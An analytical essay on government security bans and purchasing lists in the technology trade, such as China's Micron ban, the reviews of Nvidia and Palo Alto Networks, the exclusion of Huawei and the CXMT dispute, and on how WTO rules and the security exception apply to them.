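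Reuters reported in 2025 that CXMT, YMTC, Samsung and SK Hynix were among the companies that benefited from the data centre boom that Micron missed. By then CXMT was selling DDR5, so the ban helped it more than in 2023. Retaliation and a genuine fear of losing American supplies best explain why the ban began, though protecting Chinese chipmakers better explains why officials might be in no hurry to lift it.

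### CXMT's growth and the memory shortage

CXMT's revenue rose from about 8.3 billion yuan in 2022 to only 9.1 billion in 2023, the year of the ban, when it lost some 16 billion yuan. In 2024 its revenue jumped to about 24 billion yuan. Higher prices helped every memory maker that year, but CXMT grew much faster than Micron, whose revenue rose 62 percent in fiscal 2024.

The ban probably accounts for little of this difference. CXMT was starting from a small base and opening new production lines, which state investors had helped to finance. Its customers included phone makers such as Xiaomi, which could still buy from Micron under the ban. Chinese companies also had a reason to look for domestic suppliers whatever the CAC did, because American export rules could change at any time.

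CXMT applied in December 2025 to raise 29.5 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange and listed its shares in 2026, during a worldwide memory shortage. AI data centres were buying enormous amounts of HBM. Because HBM takes more factory space and silicon than the same amount of ordinary DRAM, manufacturers that switched to it made less ordinary DRAM. Prices rose for both. Micron's revenue was $41.46 billion in the quarter to May 2026, up from $9.30 billion a year earlier (Micron, 2026). Its managers expect supply to remain tight beyond 2027 (S&P Global, 2026).

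CXMT's results for the first half of 2026 therefore can't show how much the ban helped it. In a shortage this severe, a company that makes usable memory can sell nearly all of it at a high price, even without a ban on a competitor. A better test would compare CXMT's share of purchases by infrastructure operators, which are barred from buying Micron's chips, with its share of purchases by Chinese phone makers, which can still buy them. If the ban helped CXMT, its share should have grown more among the operators once it had DDR5 to sell. The figures needed for this comparison don't seem to be public.

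In 2023 an operator could replace Micron at a low price, but the shortage meant that in 2026 it had to compete for scarce chips with one fewer supplier to buy from. This increased the risk of interruption that the ban was supposed to reduce. Chinese memory may also not be an equal substitute yet. A senior Micron executive said in September 2026 that its technology was at least two generations ahead of its Chinese competitors', though he was speaking to investors and had an incentive to emphasise the lead.

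### Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks

On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI processors, and demanded that it explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip and submit documents. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with American export limits. The CAC did not announce a formal cybersecurity review.

The CAC was more specific about Nvidia than it had been about Micron. It said American experts had described Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as mature, and it referred to calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported AI chips. A bill introduced that May would have required a way to verify their location. This gave China a good reason to ask about tracking, but a proposal for future chips doesn't show that the H20 already had such features, and the CAC published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its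 chips contained backdoors or remote off switches.

Simple retaliation is a weaker explanation here than in Micron's case, because Washington had agreed about two weeks earlier to let Nvidia resume H20 sales. That decision exposed Huawei and other Chinese makers of AI chips to more competition. Chinese officials soon discouraged domestic companies from buying the H20, which helped those chipmakers. Discouraging purchases could also have improved China's bargaining position in negotiations over more powerful American chips, so protection wasn't the only possible motive.

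The CAC used the formal procedure again on 6 August 2026, when it opened a review of Palo Alto Networks, an American company that sells firewalls and other security products. *US cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks faces review in China* (China Daily, 2026) lists the stated aims as keeping critical infrastructure running safely, preventing cybersecurity risks and safeguarding national security. The CAC didn't identify the products under review or any flaw in them. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, said the case showed the technology conflict spreading from hardware to software.

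The security argument is much stronger for a firewall than for a memory chip. A firewall inspects the traffic that enters and leaves a network, and its manufacturer regularly updates its software. A hostile government that controlled those updates could spy on the network or shut it down. The Measures list cybersecurity equipment among the products they cover, whereas memory chips are covered only if they count as "mass storage devices" or fall under a general clause at the end of the list.

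There are also strong arguments for retaliation and protection as motives. China opened the review one day after it announced restrictions on other American companies, and it described those restrictions as a response to American measures. It didn't link the review to the restrictions, and eSecurity Planet quotes a researcher at a Chinese trade institute who defended the scrutiny of foreign technology in critical infrastructure. Chinese companies could also replace Palo Alto Networks sooner than CXMT could replace Micron, since Huawei and H3C already sell overlapping products.

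Palo Alto Networks said in August that it could still supply and support its Chinese customers. It doesn't publish its revenue from China, so outsiders may never be able to measure any loss the way they can for Micron. China had announced no result by early December. The ordinary stages allow at most 60 working days after the opening notice, and that time had passed. The office may have paused the deadline to wait for documents, the agencies may have disagreed and moved the review to the special procedure, or the office may have finished without telling the public.

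## Bans and purchasing lists based on a supplier's country

China claimed to have examined Micron's products before it told operators to stop buying them, but many governments restrict purchases without any such review. An official body publishes a list of suppliers, countries or approved products, and state buyers and licensed companies have to follow it. A company excluded for its origin can't get back in by improving its product.

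A blacklist names the suppliers to avoid and leaves the market open to everyone else. An approved list names the only products that officials may buy, and it can protect a home firm with a much smaller loss to consumers for each dollar of profit the firm gains. In the earlier example with three foreign firms and one home firm, a regulator with no security motive would ban one of the foreign firms only if it valued a dollar of home profit at more than $3.25 of consumer surplus. If it approved only the home firm, the price would rise from $46 to $70 and consumers would lose $1,008, but the home firm's profit would rise from $36 to $900. Valuing a dollar of home profit at $1.17 of consumer surplus would be enough to justify approving only the home firm.

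Governments can enforce a list through their own purchasing, through the conditions of an operator's licence, or by banning the sale of a product. China relies mainly on purchasing, because the state owns most of the country's big banks, power companies and telephone operators.

### China's approved lists

Chinese officials call the effort to replace foreign technology *xinchuang*, a contraction of the Chinese phrase for "IT application innovation". Its main measures have spread from government offices to state companies and then to AI data centres.

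| Date | Measure | Who has to follow it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Communist Party order | Government offices and public institutions | Foreign computers and software, in stages from 2020 to 2022 |
| September 2022 | Document 79 | State-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors | Foreign software, by 2027 |
| December 2023 | Approved list | Government bodies above township level | Processors and operating systems not on the list |
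| November 2025 (reported) | Guidance on AI chips | Data centres with state funding | Foreign AI chips |
| January 2026 (reported) | Instruction on security software | An unknown number of Chinese companies | Products from about a dozen American and Israeli companies |

Most of this became public through press reports. According to the Wall Street Journal, officials showed Document 79 to executives but didn't let them copy it.

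A state testing centre published the approved list on 26 December 2023. All 18 processors on it came from Chinese companies, such as Huawei and the state-backed Phytium. The Financial Times reported that applicants had to submit their full code and documentation, but that the most important criterion was how much of the design, development and production took place in China. A foreign company could apply in theory, but it would have to disclose its code and move its engineering to China. Some of the listed processors use the same basic instruction set as Intel's and AMD's, so officials can't have thought that technology too dangerous to use. The location criterion makes more sense as protection against an American export ban, although it also benefits Chinese chipmakers.

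The list had no visible effect on total sales of American processors in China. Intel's revenue from China rose from $14.9 billion in 2023 to $15.5 billion in 2024, and AMD's rose from $3.4 billion to $6.2 billion. These totals include chips for private customers and for computers that China exports, so they could hide a large drop in sales to government offices. IBM, which depended more on state banks, sold about a fifth less in China in 2023, though a weak economy may have contributed. As a rough indication of the business at stake, the Chinese brokerage Zheshang Securities estimated that replacing computer systems in government and eight major industries would cost 660 billion yuan between 2023 and 2027.

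The guidance on AI chips went further than the Micron ban, which did not apply to chips already installed. Reuters reported that state-funded data centres less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. American export controls caused much of that fall. The guidance will matter more if the United States relaxes those controls, because it keeps part of the market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

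In January 2026, China told companies to stop using security software from suppliers that included Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Israel's Check Point. Reuters' sources said officials feared that the software could send confidential data abroad. Some of the suppliers said they did no business in China, so they had little to lose. China didn't open its formal review of Palo Alto Networks until August, seven months later.

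China also has a gentler way to favour domestic suppliers. Since 1 January 2026, government buyers comparing bids have had to treat goods made in China as 20 percent cheaper than their actual price. The rule is public, limits how much extra the state will pay, and can benefit foreign companies with factories in China.

### Huawei and the American list

The United States excluded Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, in several steps. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment. In 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, which restricts sales to Huawei but not purchases from it. In March 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, published its "Covered List", which included Huawei and four other Chinese companies.

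The FCC adds equipment to the list, without testing it first, when Congress or a national security agency has determined that it poses an unacceptable risk. Operators can't spend federal subsidies on listed equipment, and since November 2022 the FCC has refused to authorise new models, so nobody can legally sell them in the United States. Small rural operators had bought a lot of Huawei equipment because it was cheap, and Congress eventually provided $4.98 billion to replace it and similar equipment from ZTE.

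Protecting a home firm doesn't explain this well, because the United States had no large maker of 5G radio equipment. The companies with the most to gain were Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung. Ericsson and Nokia weren't state-owned in the usual sense. Ericsson's most powerful shareholders are private Swedish investment companies, and the Finnish state's investment company has held only a small stake in Nokia since 2018.

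When Sweden excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in October 2020, Ericsson's chief executive lobbied against the decision because he feared Chinese retaliation. He had good reason to fear it, as Ericsson's share of China Mobile's main 5G contracts fell from about 11 percent in 2020 to 2 percent in 2021.

The FCC's treatment of drones looks more protectionist. In December 2025 it added new drone models from every foreign country to the Covered List, including allies that are unlikely to order a manufacturer to spy on Americans. It soon granted temporary exemptions for drones the Pentagon had approved and for products with enough American content. American content may make supplies more reliable, but it is weak evidence that a drone is secure. *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* (Morales, 2026) reported in August that the US government was also considering a ban on Chinese networking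 parts in data centres.

### What Britain found when it tested Huawei

Britain examined Huawei's products for a decade before banning them. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre near Oxford where British staff with security clearance could inspect its code. Huawei paid for the centre, but the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, later chaired its oversight board, which published reports from 2015.

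The board's 2019 report described flaws in enough detail for Huawei to repair them. The software for one 4G base station, for example, had contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. When someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, engineers have to update every copy, and they can easily miss one. The inspectors also struggled to confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. The board concluded that it could give only limited assurance about the risks to national security. But the NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

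Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion on improving its software. Britain's reports on Huawei gave the public, and the company itself, far more to check than China's notice about Micron did. But Britain published nothing comparable on Ericsson or Nokia, so readers could not verify a senior NCSC official's statement that Huawei's security was worse than its competitors'.

The reports didn't lead directly to the ban. Britain knew about all these flaws in January 2020, when it decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of its 5G networks and limit it to 35 percent of the rest. In July it told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove all of it by the end of 2027. The official reason for the change was a new American rule that cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The NCSC said it could no longer vouch for Huawei's equipment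 if the company had to redesign it around other chips. Washington had also pressed Britain for a ban, and President Trump claimed much of the credit for it. The British government expected its decisions on Huawei to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

### The European Union's 2026 proposals

The European Union left the decision on Huawei to its members. In 2020 it recommended that they restrict high-risk suppliers, but by June 2023 only 10 of the 27 had used their powers to do so. On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed making restrictions compulsory. The EU could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern, partly because of its laws, and list suppliers from that country or under its control as high-risk. Mobile operators would have 36 months after the list was published to remove key components made by those suppliers, and similar restrictions could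 apply across 18 critical sectors. The European Parliament and member governments must approve the proposal before it can become law.

Huawei objected that the Commission was judging companies by their country instead of by evidence and technical standards. The five questions for judging a case show how the Commission's proposal compares with the Chinese and American measures.

| | China's approved list | American exclusion of Huawei | EU proposal |
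|---|---|---|---|
| Same terms for foreign firms? | Only if they do most of their engineering in China | No. Huawei has no technical condition to meet | No, for suppliers from a designated country |
| Published test and findings? | The list is public, but not the full assessments | The legal grounds are public, but much of the evidence is classified | The main assessment would be of the country, not the product |
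| Same rule for home products? | Chinese processors also need approval | No comparable home product existed | European suppliers would not be high-risk by origin |
| Less restrictive measure available? | A price preference | A limit on Huawei's share, as Britain first planned | Restrictions on sensitive parts of a network only |
| Who gains, and can home firms supply? | Chinese chipmakers, which can supply office computers | Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung, all foreign | Ericsson and Nokia, which can supply mobile networks |

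Protection is a more plausible motive in Europe than in the United States, because Ericsson and Nokia are European. But many governments had been reluctant to use the powers the Commission was asking for, which would be odd if they were eager to help the two companies.

### Judging the supplier instead of the product

Australia gave the clearest argument for judging by origin when it excluded Huawei from 5G in August 2018. It warned operators about suppliers "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". China's 2017 intelligence law requires all organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Testing equipment can't remove this risk, because the manufacturer regularly updates its software. An update could make a harmless base station dangerous, even if everyone at the company is honest now. Replacing a network takes years, so a government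 can't wait for a hostile update before it acts.

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the antivirus software of Kaspersky, a Russian company, because the Russian government could direct its operations. Kaspersky had offered to let an independent party verify its products, and the department decided this wouldn't be enough. The department was probably right about the risk, since antivirus software has access to almost everything on a computer. But no company can prove it would disobey an order it has never received, so it is hard to think of anything Kaspersky could have offered, other than leaving Russian control, that would have changed the decision.

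The argument also applies to American companies, which have to obey orders from the US government. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, described how the agency intercepted network equipment on its way to customers and installed spying tools. China's instruction against American security software follows the same reasoning as the ban on Kaspersky.

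I conclude from this that almost any government can use the argument against almost any foreign supplier, but not that every origin-based ban is a pretext.

It is easier to check what a ban covers than to predict whether a supplier would obey a hostile order from its government. Such an order could do real harm through a 5G base station or a firewall but much less through a memory chip, and there is little fear of one when a drone comes from an allied country.

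### Apple, Micron and CXMT

In 2026 American politicians tried to keep CXMT, Micron's Chinese competitor, out of American companies' products. The Pentagon had put CXMT on its list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2025. According to Global Times' *CXMT's lawsuit pushes back against groundless US tech bullying* (2026), the Pentagon published a notice removing the company in February 2026 and withdrew the notice the same day. It confirmed the listing in June. The list grew from 134 to 188 companies over that period.

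The listing doesn't stop a private company from buying CXMT's chips. A separate law bars federal agencies from acquiring products that contain chips from CXMT or YMTC, but only from December 2027. Constantin (2026) reported in June, in *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT*, that Apple still wanted the government's approval before buying CXMT's chips. Memory prices had quadrupled in a year, and Apple had just raised the prices of its Macs and iPads. Apple proposed to use Chinese memory only in products sold outside the United States.

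Micron lobbied hard against the plan. *Trump caught between Apple and Micron in fight over Chinese chips* (2026), ChinaTechNews' reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Micron executives told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Chinese sales to American technology companies could destroy the domestic memory industry, regardless of where Apple sold the finished products. Apple replied that Micron's gross margins of over 80 percent were evidence of price gouging and that Micron was investing too slowly.

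Members of Congress sided with Micron. In July the Republican and Democrat leading a House push asked Lutnick to consider CXMT for the Entity List and to bar American companies from buying Chinese memory for AI systems, data centres, federal computers or critical infrastructure. China's ban on Micron covers only critical infrastructure. Their letter, summarised in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026), also called for tighter export controls so that Chinese memory makers "will never catch up to their Western counterparts".

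Two weeks later a group of senators asked Apple to avoid Chinese memory even in devices sold in China. Their letter, published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office (2026), pointed out that state-owned shareholders had held over 35 percent of CXMT before it listed its shares, and that state capital had sustained it through heavy losses. Many of the senators represented states where Micron and SK Hynix were building factories, according to the news article *Senators Warn Apple not to Buy Memory from Chinese Companies* (Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026). Schumer himself connected the request to American factories in a press release from his office, *Schumer Demands Apple Reject Chinese Military-Linked Chips*, which urged Apple to buy chips stamped "Made in America".

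Micron also depends on public money, though much less than CXMT did. The federal government awarded it $6.44 billion in direct funding for factories in New York, Idaho and Virginia, according to NIST's page *Micron (New York)*, which calls Micron the only memory chip manufacturer based in the United States. The trade publication Manufacturing Dive also reports $5.5 billion from New York State, incentives from Idaho and a federal tax credit that Micron expected to cover up to 25 percent of qualifying investment. At that rate, the credit on about $26 billion of investment would equal the federal award. This financing makes Micron a state-backed champion, even without state ownership. Micron earned $28.24 billion in a single quarter of 2026, so by then it hardly needed the help.

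Sobolik, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, argues that CXMT and YMTC take part in China's strategy of combining civilian and military technology and pose an espionage risk to defence suppliers. American officials also feared that memory from consumer electronics could end up in military equipment, according to the Korean news report *美의회, CXMT 국가안보 조사 추진* (Hwang, 2026). These concerns are reasons to check what the Pentagon buys, but they don't explain why Apple should avoid CXMT's chips in an iPhone sold in Shanghai.

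The House members' better argument for a broad ban was that any purchase would help finance a company useful to the Chinese military. This argument doesn't depend on a flaw in the chip or on where Apple sells the phone. But it would apply to almost any advanced Chinese manufacturer, and Apple's orders might not have added much to CXMT's income, because the company could already sell nearly everything it made during a shortage.

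For the same reason, Apple's plan probably wouldn't have lowered memory prices much at first. If CXMT had sold chips to Apple instead of to its Chinese customers, those customers would have had to buy more from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron. The senators also noted that CXMT sometimes charged more than its competitors. Micron had more to fear after the shortage, when a Chinese supplier with Apple's approval and state finance could keep expanding while prices fell. This is a serious concern about subsidies, and a tariff or subsidy rule could address it more directly than a security ban.

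Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in August that the administration was "not in favor" of Apple's plan to use Chinese memory chips (iClarified, *Commerce Secretary Opposes Apple's Chinese Memory Chip Plan*, 2026). Semafor reported that Apple was testing CXMT's chips in iPhones and MacBooks around then.

The evidence of protectionism is stronger here than in China's ban on Micron, because the domestic firm lobbied for the exclusion and its supporters openly discussed jobs and market share. The difference may be partly because American lobbying is easier to observe. If CXMT asked Chinese officials to act against Micron in 2023, outsiders probably wouldn't know.

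CXMT also had a legal remedy that Micron may have lacked in China. On 28 August it sued the Pentagon in a federal court in Washington to get off the list, as AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026) reported. CXMT argued that the decision was arbitrary and that its chips are only for civilian and commercial use. A similar case succeeded in 2021, when a judge blocked the listing of the phone maker Xiaomi. The Pentagon had relied partly on an award the Chinese government gave to Xiaomi's founder, and it removed the company after the ruling. But in 2025 another judge upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI, despite rejecting several of the Pentagon's arguments. CXMT's large state shareholders may make its case harder to win than Xiaomi's.

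## What trade law forbids and why it rarely stops these measures

CXMT could sue the Pentagon on its own, but only governments can bring a case at the WTO. A firm that loses a foreign market to a technical regulation or a security ban has to persuade a member government to complain. A panel, usually of three trade specialists, then decides whether the measure breaks a WTO agreement. WAPI would probably have broken some WTO rules. A ban on a single supplier is harder to challenge under those rules, and a government that loses can often ignore the ruling.

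### What the rules require

The strictest duties in the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) apply only to technical regulations, and the leading ruling on what counts as one is *EC – Sardines* (2002). A European regulation let sellers use the name "preserved sardines" only for *Sardina pilchardus*, a species found mainly in European waters. Peru wanted to sell a Pacific species under that name. The WTO's Appellate Body applied a test under which a technical regulation must cover an identifiable product or group of products, lay down at least one characteristic of the product, and be mandatory. The European regulation met all three conditions. It never mentioned the Peruvian fish, but it made that fish identifiable by excluding it.

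Article 2.1 of the agreement forbids a technical regulation from treating imports worse than similar domestic products or similar products from another country. A regulation can break this rule without mentioning nationality. In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove but exempted menthol. Most of the clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, while the menthol ones were mainly American. The Appellate Body ruled in 2012 that a regulation may burden imports more than domestic products only if the difference comes entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction. The United States lost because menthol, like clove, makes it easier for young people to start smoking.

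Article 2.2 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, taking into account the risks of not achieving it. National security is one of the listed aims, so a government can defend a security standard without invoking an exception. The complaining government usually has to propose an alternative that would achieve the aim equally well and restrict trade less.

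Under Article 2.4, a government must base its regulation on the relevant international standard if one exists or is nearly complete, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's aim. In the sardine case, the panel required the European side to prove that the international standard for canned sardines was unsuitable, partly because a government knows its own aims best. The Appellate Body reversed this and required Peru to prove that the standard was effective and appropriate. Peru objected that a government might not explain its aims fully. The judges replied that WTO members must assume each other's good faith, but this does little to help a complainant when a government keeps its reasons secret. Peru still won, because the international standard required labels that would distinguish its fish from the European species.

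The national treatment rule in Article III:4 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) applies to any law or requirement that affects the sale or purchase of goods inside a country. A panel asks whether the imported and home products are alike, judging by their physical properties, uses, tariff category and how consumers see them, and whether the imported ones get worse treatment. A government that breaks the rule can still rely on the general exceptions in Article XX, for example if the measure is necessary to protect health or to enforce a law that itself complies with the GATT. It must also apply the measure without arbitrary discrimination.

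### Would WAPI have lost?

WAPI, a compulsory encryption method for wireless equipment, easily meets the sardine test. Cromer argued in 2005 that WAPI violated both agreements and that the general exceptions would not justify it.

The argument about international standards is weaker than it looks. Cromer relied on ISO's recognition of Wi-Fi, but the version ISO had adopted by 2003 dated from 1999 and used WEP, the flawed original encryption. The United States would have had to prove that this standard could protect Chinese users. Cromer suggested doing this by showing that the rest of the world considered Wi-Fi secure enough, which would have been difficult when the IEEE itself was replacing WEP. China could also have pointed out that WAPI changed only the security part of the Wi-Fi standard.

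The United States could have argued that 802.11i, the replacement, was nearly complete. But ISO members didn't vote for it until March 2006, and whether the IEEE counts as an international standards body for this purpose is debatable. The IEEE accepts members from any country, but they are individuals and companies, not national standards bodies. If China had kept the ban after the 2006 ballot, its position would have been much weaker, because the Appellate Body held in the sardine case that Article 2.4 also applies to regulations already in force.

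Cromer's objection to the licensing terms is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the quality of Wi-Fi's encryption. Direct licensing by the government would have restricted trade less, which matters under Article 2.2. The national treatment claim is also strongest against the licensing terms. Cromer mainly compares foreign Wi-Fi equipment with Chinese WAPI equipment, but the ban applied to Chinese Wi-Fi equipment too. The better comparison, which Cromer makes in a footnote, is between foreign and Chinese manufacturers that both wanted to make WAPI equipment. Cromer adds there that the strongest foreign firms might have had the most trouble getting a licence, since their competitors had the most to lose.

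The United States would therefore probably have won on the licences but might have lost on WAPI itself. China could then have complied by licensing the cipher directly while keeping it compulsory. Foreign chipmakers would no longer have had to share secrets with competitors, but they would still have had to build a separate version for China.

The threat of a WTO case may have influenced China more than a ruling could. In March 2004, the month of the American letter about WAPI, the United States began WTO proceedings over China's 17 percent tax on semiconductors, which rebates reduced to no more than 6 percent for domestic producers. The two governments settled that dispute without a ruling too. Cromer notes that China withdrew both policies only after American pressure that included threats to use the WTO, though the chipmakers' refusal to supply China also put pressure on it in the WAPI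 dispute.

### The security exception

China's remaining defence would have been GATT Article XXI, the security exception. It lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action relates to nuclear materials or military supplies or occurs during a war "or other emergency in international relations". No panel had interpreted the exception when Cromer wrote, and Cromer thought China might win by arguing that it alone could judge its own security needs.

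The first ruling came in April 2019, in a case that Ukraine brought against Russia. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, forcing trucks and trains to detour through Belarus and banning some goods altogether. Russia argued that a panel could not review its decision at all. Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reprint most of the panel's reasoning, which leads to the following steps when a government claims an emergency:

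1. The panel decides for itself whether there was a war or an emergency in international relations. An emergency can include latent armed conflict, heightened tension or general instability around a country, but an ordinary political or economic dispute is not enough.
2. The government must have taken the measure during the emergency.
3. The government must describe the security interests at stake. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more specific it has to be.
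4. It must be plausible that the measure protects those interests.

After that, the government alone decides whether the measure is necessary. A panel therefore can't reject it on the grounds that a less trade-restrictive measure would have worked, as it could under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement.

Russia met these conditions with very little explanation. To avoid disclosing information, it described the emergency partly as a hypothetical question, but the United Nations General Assembly had already recognised that the situation involved armed conflict. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, in *Separating the Political from the Economic*, find obvious economic motives for the restrictions and question whether Russia acted in good faith. If they are right, a government with a real emergency can also protect its industries, as long as the measure is plausibly connected to security.

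A security defence can still fail the plausibility requirement. In 2020 a panel accepted that an emergency in Saudi Arabia's relations with Qatar justified measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But the panel saw no plausible security reason for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company that was pirating the broadcaster's programmes.

The United States lost several cases at the first step. In December 2022, panels rejected its security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye. Another panel ruled against it that month over a requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China. According to the WTO's 2022 report, the rule treated Hong Kong's goods worse than goods from elsewhere, and the United States had not shown that an emergency existed. The panel accepted that many governments were highly concerned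 about human rights in Hong Kong, but ruled that the situation had not reached the "requisite gravity". According to a legal note on the case, *United States–Origin Marking Requirement*, the ruling reinforced the approach of earlier panels.

The American government rejected the Hong Kong ruling and kept the labels. Its trade spokesman said it would not "cede our judgment or decision-making over essential security matters to the WTO", according to The Star's *WTO rules for Hong Kong in its trade dispute with US* (2022). During the case, it had argued that WTO members never agreed to legal review of such decisions (USTR, *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America*, 2022). But the negotiating records that the Russian panel examined make this doubtful. In 1947 an American delegate warned against an exception so broad that countries would adopt commercial measures "under the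 guise of security".

It is also unclear whether the exception covers the TBT Agreement. Its preamble recognises that governments may protect their essential security, but the agreement has no separate exception like Article XXI. The two sides in the Hong Kong case disagreed about this, as USTR's *U.S. Oral Opening Statement* (2022) shows. The panel decided the case under the GATT and did not settle the question.

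China probably couldn't have defended WAPI under the security exception as panels now interpret it. Wi-Fi's broken encryption was a security problem, but nothing in China's foreign relations in 2003 resembled an emergency.

### The Micron ban

The Micron ban is harder to challenge than WAPI because it may not be a technical regulation. China named a manufacturer without specifying any characteristics for its memory chips. In a 2014 case about a European ban on seal products, the Appellate Body decided that exceptions based on who had hunted the seal and why did not lay down product characteristics. A ban based on who made a chip looks similar. *What is a "Technical Regulation" in the TBT Agreement?* criticises the seal decision as arbitrary, so a future panel might draw the line elsewhere. If the decision stands, a government can avoid the duties on necessity and international standards by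 banning a supplier without setting a technical requirement.

The GATT would still apply, but its rules compare goods by where they come from, and Micron made most of its chips in Taiwan, Japan and Singapore in 2023. A complaining government could argue that China treated these imports worse than similar Chinese chips. China could reply that it was not discriminating against imports, since operators could still buy from Samsung, SK Hynix and Kioxia. Kioxia makes its chips in Japan, so China was excluding some Japanese memory and accepting the rest. This makes discrimination by country difficult to prove, even if China chose Micron because it was American.

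A complaint about the procedure might be more promising. GATT Article X requires governments to administer their trade rules in a uniform, impartial and reasonable way, and a ban without a public explanation could be challenged under that article. When China joined the WTO, it also promised to let firms appeal many trade-related administrative decisions to an independent tribunal. If the Micron decision falls under that promise and Chinese courts would not hear an appeal, China has broken the promise.

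China could answer any of these claims with the security exception. The GATT would let it withhold secret findings, but it would still have to establish an emergency and describe the interests at risk. A dispute over chip exports is probably too ordinary to count as an emergency, while tension over Taiwan might come closer. The United States claims that each government is the sole judge of its own security, so by its own argument, an American complaint should end once China invokes the exception. China, however, would find it hard to object to a review, because it told the panel in the Russian case that such claims are open to review, though it urged "extreme caution". It also began a WTO case against the American chip export controls in December 2022.

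### Why governments can ignore the rules

Much of China's preference for domestic technology falls outside these rules because the government is the customer. GATT national treatment doesn't cover goods that government agencies buy for their own use, and the TBT Agreement excludes the specifications for such purchases. China applied in 2007 to join the separate WTO agreement on government purchasing, but hadn't joined when it published its list of approved processors in 2023.

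When China joined the WTO, it accepted that purchases by state-owned companies for commercial purposes would not count as government purchasing. The exemption for government purchasing therefore doesn't cover an order that tells a state-owned bank or telephone company to stop buying foreign software. Document 79 gave such an order, but it was never published, so a complaining government would first have to prove what it contained.

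Even a government that wins before a panel may not get a binding ruling. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A losing government can still appeal, which leaves the panel's report without legal force. The United States did so after the Hong Kong ruling. China, the European Union, Japan and other members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, so a European or Japanese case against China could still produce a binding result. Japan joined the arrangement shortly before the Micron ban and could have filed a complaint about Micron's Japanese-made chips.

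The process is also slow for a technology company. Ukraine waited more than two and a half years between its first request for talks and the panel's report, while China dropped its WAPI deadline less than five months after announcing the ban. If a government loses and refuses to comply, the winning government can get permission to retaliate with its own trade barriers, but the excluded firm receives nothing for its lost sales.

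Firms may prefer not to complain. A WTO case needs evidence about contracts and lost customers, and the firm that supplies it may depend on licences from the government it is accusing. Micron still had a factory in Xi'an to protect after the ban, and less than a month later it announced a further investment there of 4.3 billion yuan. Its situation shows why a firm with assets in a country might try to improve relations before considering a lawsuit, though the investment doesn't prove that Micron feared reprisals.

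### Raising a concern without a lawsuit

WTO members challenge technical regulations more often in the committee that oversees the TBT Agreement than through formal disputes. A government can raise a "specific trade concern" about another member's existing or proposed regulation, ask for an explanation and suggest changes. Other governments can join in. They don't have to prove a breach, but the committee can't order any changes. Members must normally notify proposed technical regulations that depart from international standards and could significantly affect trade, so that others can comment before the text is final. Governments can skip this comment period for urgent problems of safety or national security.

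WTO members often raise trade concerns in the Technical Barriers to Trade Committee. They discussed 79 concerns in four days in November 2026, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). An earlier WTO monitoring report counted 201 concerns before the committee in its review period, including 11 persistent ones.

It is harder to find out how often the discussions work. The best recent figure comes from a different body, the Council for Trade in Goods. The WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026) reports that members had fully or partly resolved 35 percent of the 241 concerns raised in the council between 1995 and May 2026. This counts only outcomes that members reported, and some governments may have changed their rules for reasons unrelated to the discussions.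 The council also receives many of the more political disputes, so the committee on technical barriers may resolve a larger share of its concerns.

WTO members also discuss security restrictions in the organization's services council. Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows the WTO, reported that in 2026 China urged the European Union there to delete or rewrite its proposed provisions on "high-risk suppliers" and "non-technical risks". Yet China's own security reviews consider whether politics might interrupt a supplier's deliveries. Such a discussion can expose this contradiction, but it can't make either side change its policy.

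### Is an AI model a good or a service?

Marceau and Trachtman explain in *A Map of the World Trade Organization Law of Domestic Regulation* that the TBT Agreement is one of the WTO's agreements on trade in goods. The agreement clearly applies to safety requirements for a robot or medical device that contains AI. A model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, which comes under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). An open-weight model is harder to classify because the customer downloads and runs a copy, much as people once bought software on a disc. WTO members have never settled whether such downloads are goods or services.

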